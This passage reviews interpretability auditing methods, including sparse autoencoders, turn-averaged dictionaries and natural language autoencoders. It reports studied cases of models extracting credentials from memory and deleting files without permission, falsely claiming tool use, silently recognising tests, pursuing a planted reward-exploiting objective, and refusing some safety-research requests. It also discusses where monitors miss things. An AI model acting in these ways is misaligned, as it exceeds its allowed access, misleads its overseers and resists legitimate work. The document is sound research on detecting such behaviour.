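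Anthropic's steering tests on other episodes show that a correct label can still lead to a wrong prediction. In one session, a user insisted that the model sign and submit a code change, although the model lacked the necessary credentials. The model eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model proposed the most intrusive step.

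Both strengthening and weakening this feature made the search for credentials less likely, so the feature doesn't simply promote unsafe actions. When it was weakened, the model carried on by ordinary means and didn't consider reading the memory. Strengthening it often made the model stop and refuse because the task was unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, while higher strengths led mostly to refusals. An auditor who tests only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a feature does.

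Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. This would make such features harder to use as alarms, because a feature could be highly active during either misconduct or a refusal to take part in it.

The team also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It tested features alongside directions for emotions and personality traits, which it had found by contrasting stories or prompts. The reliable effects it plots came from these simpler directions rather than from the features. One useful and unexpected finding was that steering towards calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards caution had the opposite effect.

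Features also did little to explain how post-training had changed the model's misbehaviour. The effect of steering with a feature had no clear correlation with how much the feature's activity had changed, much as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The effects of individual features also changed during training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands did identify examples that had reinforced the behaviour. As in the auditing game with a planted objective, plain text search was a strong alternative to features when the investigators had the training data.

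### Averaging over a whole turn

Anthropic's dictionaries produce a list of features for every token, which makes long transcripts hard to study. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) wrote that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or particular words and are irrelevant to safety. They describe such lists as unwieldy to work with, even after using contrasting prompts to select features.

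They experimented with a *turn-averaged* sparse autoencoder. A turn is everything that the user or the assistant writes before the other replies. For a turn of T tokens, the autoencoder reconstructs the average residual stream activation:

x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ

At an L0 of 100, an ordinary dictionary gives 50,000 feature activations for a 500-token turn, while a turn-averaged dictionary gives 100.

The team trained both ordinary and turn-averaged sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset of a million conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

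Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary features did better because they often identify specific words in the turn. When Sonnet judged which features described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

These results suggest using turn-averaged features to decide which turns to read and ordinary features to examine the details. But averaging could hide the brief events that matter most in an audit. If a direction is present at strength 10 on one token of a 1,000-token turn and absent elsewhere, it contributes only 0.01 to the average, which may be too weak to activate a feature. Mythos Preview's monitoring used each feature's peak in a transcript, which preserves brief events but causes more false alarms.

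Der and colleagues present the work as preliminary. A model's preference for a description also doesn't show that the description is correct, or that it would help an auditor find anything. The subject model has about 7 billion parameters, so researchers have again tested a method on a much smaller model than those they want to audit.

### Missing measurements and outside access

The assessments omit some of the most basic figures, including reconstruction error. Anthropic says that error and sparsity remained stable when it applied the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 dictionaries to other snapshots. This supports comparisons between snapshots, but the error could still be large. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether these dictionaries capture more of their models' activations than Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary did.

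False alarm and miss rates are also hard to judge from selected episodes. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 transcripts and ten turn out to be serious. Readers shown only the three best examples would not learn about the 990 false alarms or any serious cases the monitor missed. Anthropic could estimate both rates by having people review a random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts without seeing the features. The miss rate would be harder to estimate because serious misbehaviour is rare, so the sample would need to be large.

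The cards also don't compare investigators who use features with similar investigators who don't. Anthropic already uses language models to read large numbers of training transcripts. Its review of several hundred thousand for Opus 4.5 found, among other things, false claims to have used tools. If a second group had searched the Mythos Preview transcripts using only text, Anthropic could have counted the episodes that only features revealed. Such a comparison would also need independent judges, because Claude models build the contrasting prompts and filter the flagged transcripts. The critique of Opus 4.8's card warns that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions.

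Fortune (2025) reported that two outside organisations helped to evaluate Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, independently noted that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 said less often that it might be under evaluation. It also told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some requests to help with safety research. An evaluator can make these observations about behaviour without seeing activations. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator has been able to search or steer with the features of a Claude model before release.

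To repeat Anthropic's work, outside evaluators would need the model's activations, the relevant snapshots and a representative sample of transcripts, as well as the features. Anthropic could give them supervised access to these without publishing the model's weights. The evaluators could then choose their own transcripts, including ones in which the features gave no warning.

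## Natural language autoencoders as a rival reader of activations

In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic's team found no feature for how a grader would react to the model's work, but the grader's reaction appeared repeatedly in the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method and compared it with a sparse autoencoder in an audit.

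### A description in place of a dictionary

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to compute the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

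Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or true. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would need to keep track of at that point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance after this first stage and 60% to 80% at the end of training. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, so an NLA does not obviously capture more of an activation. The main differences are in how an auditor uses the output:

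| | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Concepts that have a feature | Whatever the verbalizer can express in under 500 tokens |
| Labelling | A separate step for each feature | None, since the output is already text |
| Cost of reading an activation | One pass through a small network | Hundreds of tokens from a full-sized language model |
| Checkability | A fixed formula gives each feature's strength | Nobody can trace a phrase to a part of the activation |

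Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente's team considers it impractical to read whole transcripts much longer than this. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the compute needed by averaging activations over several tokens before describing them. On Qwen3-8B, they found the same trade-off as with turn-averaged dictionaries. Averaging over more tokens made the descriptions less likely to reveal a secret word, which was most visible at the start of the reply, but more likely to reveal that the model had made up a fact. The improvement for made-up facts stopped once the average covered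 more text than the made-up passage.

### Unspoken suspicion and odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. In each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

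The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own words on seven of those 10. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The rate was below 1% for conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

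A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so small error rates add up, as they do when a monitor checks many features. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently of the others, it would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on such text.

The measure also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model. Steering towards a direction associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. In another experiment, making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

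However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly mentioned it. The 50 randomly chosen tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. They did not repeat the measurement with sparse autoencoder features or probes, so the results don't show that an NLA detects awareness better than those tools.

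The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model replied. The researchers then suspected, and later found, training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

An auditor might have guessed this without the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour and asked for likely causes. Opus 4.1 ranked the right cause first in nine of ten attempts, while Opus 4.5 named it in its first three guesses in six of ten. For each of three other published case studies, both models named the right cause in their first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts. The NLA may still have given the researchers a reason to pursue that guess before others.

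### The planted objective without the training data

The main comparison with a sparse autoencoder used the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's auditing game, which exploits what it believes are biases in reward models. All the human teams that solved that game had found the planted documents in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier AI agents failed with a sparse autoencoder whose training text lacked those documents. For the new test, they trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text and gave different combinations of tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

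| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data, including the planted documents | No benefit over text search | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

Without training data or an NLA, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic's summary gives no separate rate for the sparse autoencoder. The NLA's success rate is not comparable with the 13% in the earlier experiment with agents, because that experiment used a different agent and different grading rules.

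In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, some of which identified the behaviour as a known reward model bias. When the agent used the sparse autoencoder, it cited features in its reports for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. This is good evidence that an NLA can express a concept that a dictionary of generic features misses.

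Part of the advantage may come from information already in the verbalizer's weights. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on the planted documents. An auditor with access to a production model could also start from a copy, but could not be sure whether a description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

The choice of layer also depended on knowing the planted objective. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the objective would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing later fed activations from 28 layers into the verbalizer at once. On Qwen3-8B, this helped it report concepts that were clearer in early layers, but they did not test the method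 on the planted objective.

The NLA had no such lead on behaviours that nobody planted. In their experiment on prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues compared the two tools directly on Gemma 3 27B, using 1,294 claims about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They measured how well an agent ranked true claims above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The NLA changed the score by −0.012 and the sparse autoencoder by −0.005, compared with reading only the transcript. With other limits on how much the agent could read, the NLA's effect ranged from −0.012 to −0.006 and the sparse autoencoder's from −0.005 to +0.004. All the 95% confidence intervals included zero, so neither tool was demonstrably better. The NLA's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

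### False statements in the descriptions

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the method's best-known failure. A passage says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The method's description correctly indicates that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis" and includes other invented details.

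Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. They also tested whether a model could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone. The results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were:

| Subject model | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Accuracy on questions about the text |
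|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a description can be correct about something the model represents internally that does not appear in the text. But an auditor cannot treat each sentence of a description as a finding. The rate of unsupported claims was lower for the larger of the two Gemma models, though two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

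Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read for themes, check details against the transcript, and confirm important conclusions with another method. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Their tests on Opus 4.6 provide some support for this advice. Broad claims were true more often than specific details, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

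It is unclear whether more training makes false or unsupported claims more common. In the original study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

They point out that the objective can fail to reward a true statement. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest achievable error is

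2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is zero, so the error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to zero, so the error is still 2. But a false detail earns a reward if it moves the reconstruction closer to the activation.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove it, which would give credit for "horizontal". Flow-NLA reduced the rate of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, so most were still unsupported.

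Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only in a short final phase improved accuracy without making them vague. However, their grading model could only check claims about the text and ignored claims about the subject model's inner state, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

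Šekrst and Geld (October 2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is correct. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They imagine a description that makes two claims about a state, that it is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstructor could do just as well if the second claim were missing, or if it were replaced with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

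They contrast this with an intervention test. Anthropic researchers had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an active feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This test could have contradicted the explanation, whereas a reconstruction score is high for any wording that leads to the right activation.

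Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using descriptions as evidence:

- Independence: test a sample of the explanations by changing the model's activations and observing its behaviour.
- Reference: report what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does.
- Stakes: require stronger evidence where a mistake would be more costly, and publish the error rate for claims that someone can check.

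The original paper contains some tests of the first kind. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd ones. Šekrst and Geld respond that this result shows the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards. The same objection applies to evaluation awareness, because a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would pass all three original checks.

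Šekrst and Geld argue convincingly about what reconstruction proves, but they go too far in saying that independent checks are unavailable where auditors most need them. An auditor can edit a description and steer a production model without knowing the model's hidden objective, a test they suggest themselves. It could show whether a state has the effect that the description implies, though it would not settle whether the state deserves the name "belief".

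One of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments is relevant to the critique, though they do not cite it. They tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B to answer a question wrongly. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. If so, better descriptions of single activations will not provide that information.

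### Whether the scaling problem has moved

An NLA doesn't need a separate feature for every rare concept, but a short description can't include everything either. If a concept accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, omitting it adds only about 0.01 to the error of an otherwise perfect reconstruction. Training therefore does little to make the verbalizer mention it, even if it is the sign of deception an auditor is looking for. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations included less information about how the model solved maths problems later in training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

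Reliability is also harder to establish for NLA descriptions than for features. Once an auditor has measured a feature's sensitivity and tested it by steering, that evidence remains useful for later, similar transcripts. The auditor can also measure how often NLA descriptions are wrong, but because each description is new, they must still check every sentence that matters, and the amount of checking grows with the amount of text.

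It is not yet clear how these problems change with model size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. The training budgets differed, so this was not a controlled comparison.

Success on a small model may also overstate what the method adds for a large one. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, age group or historical period from NLA descriptions than from the writing itself. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the writing, so an NLA has less to add.
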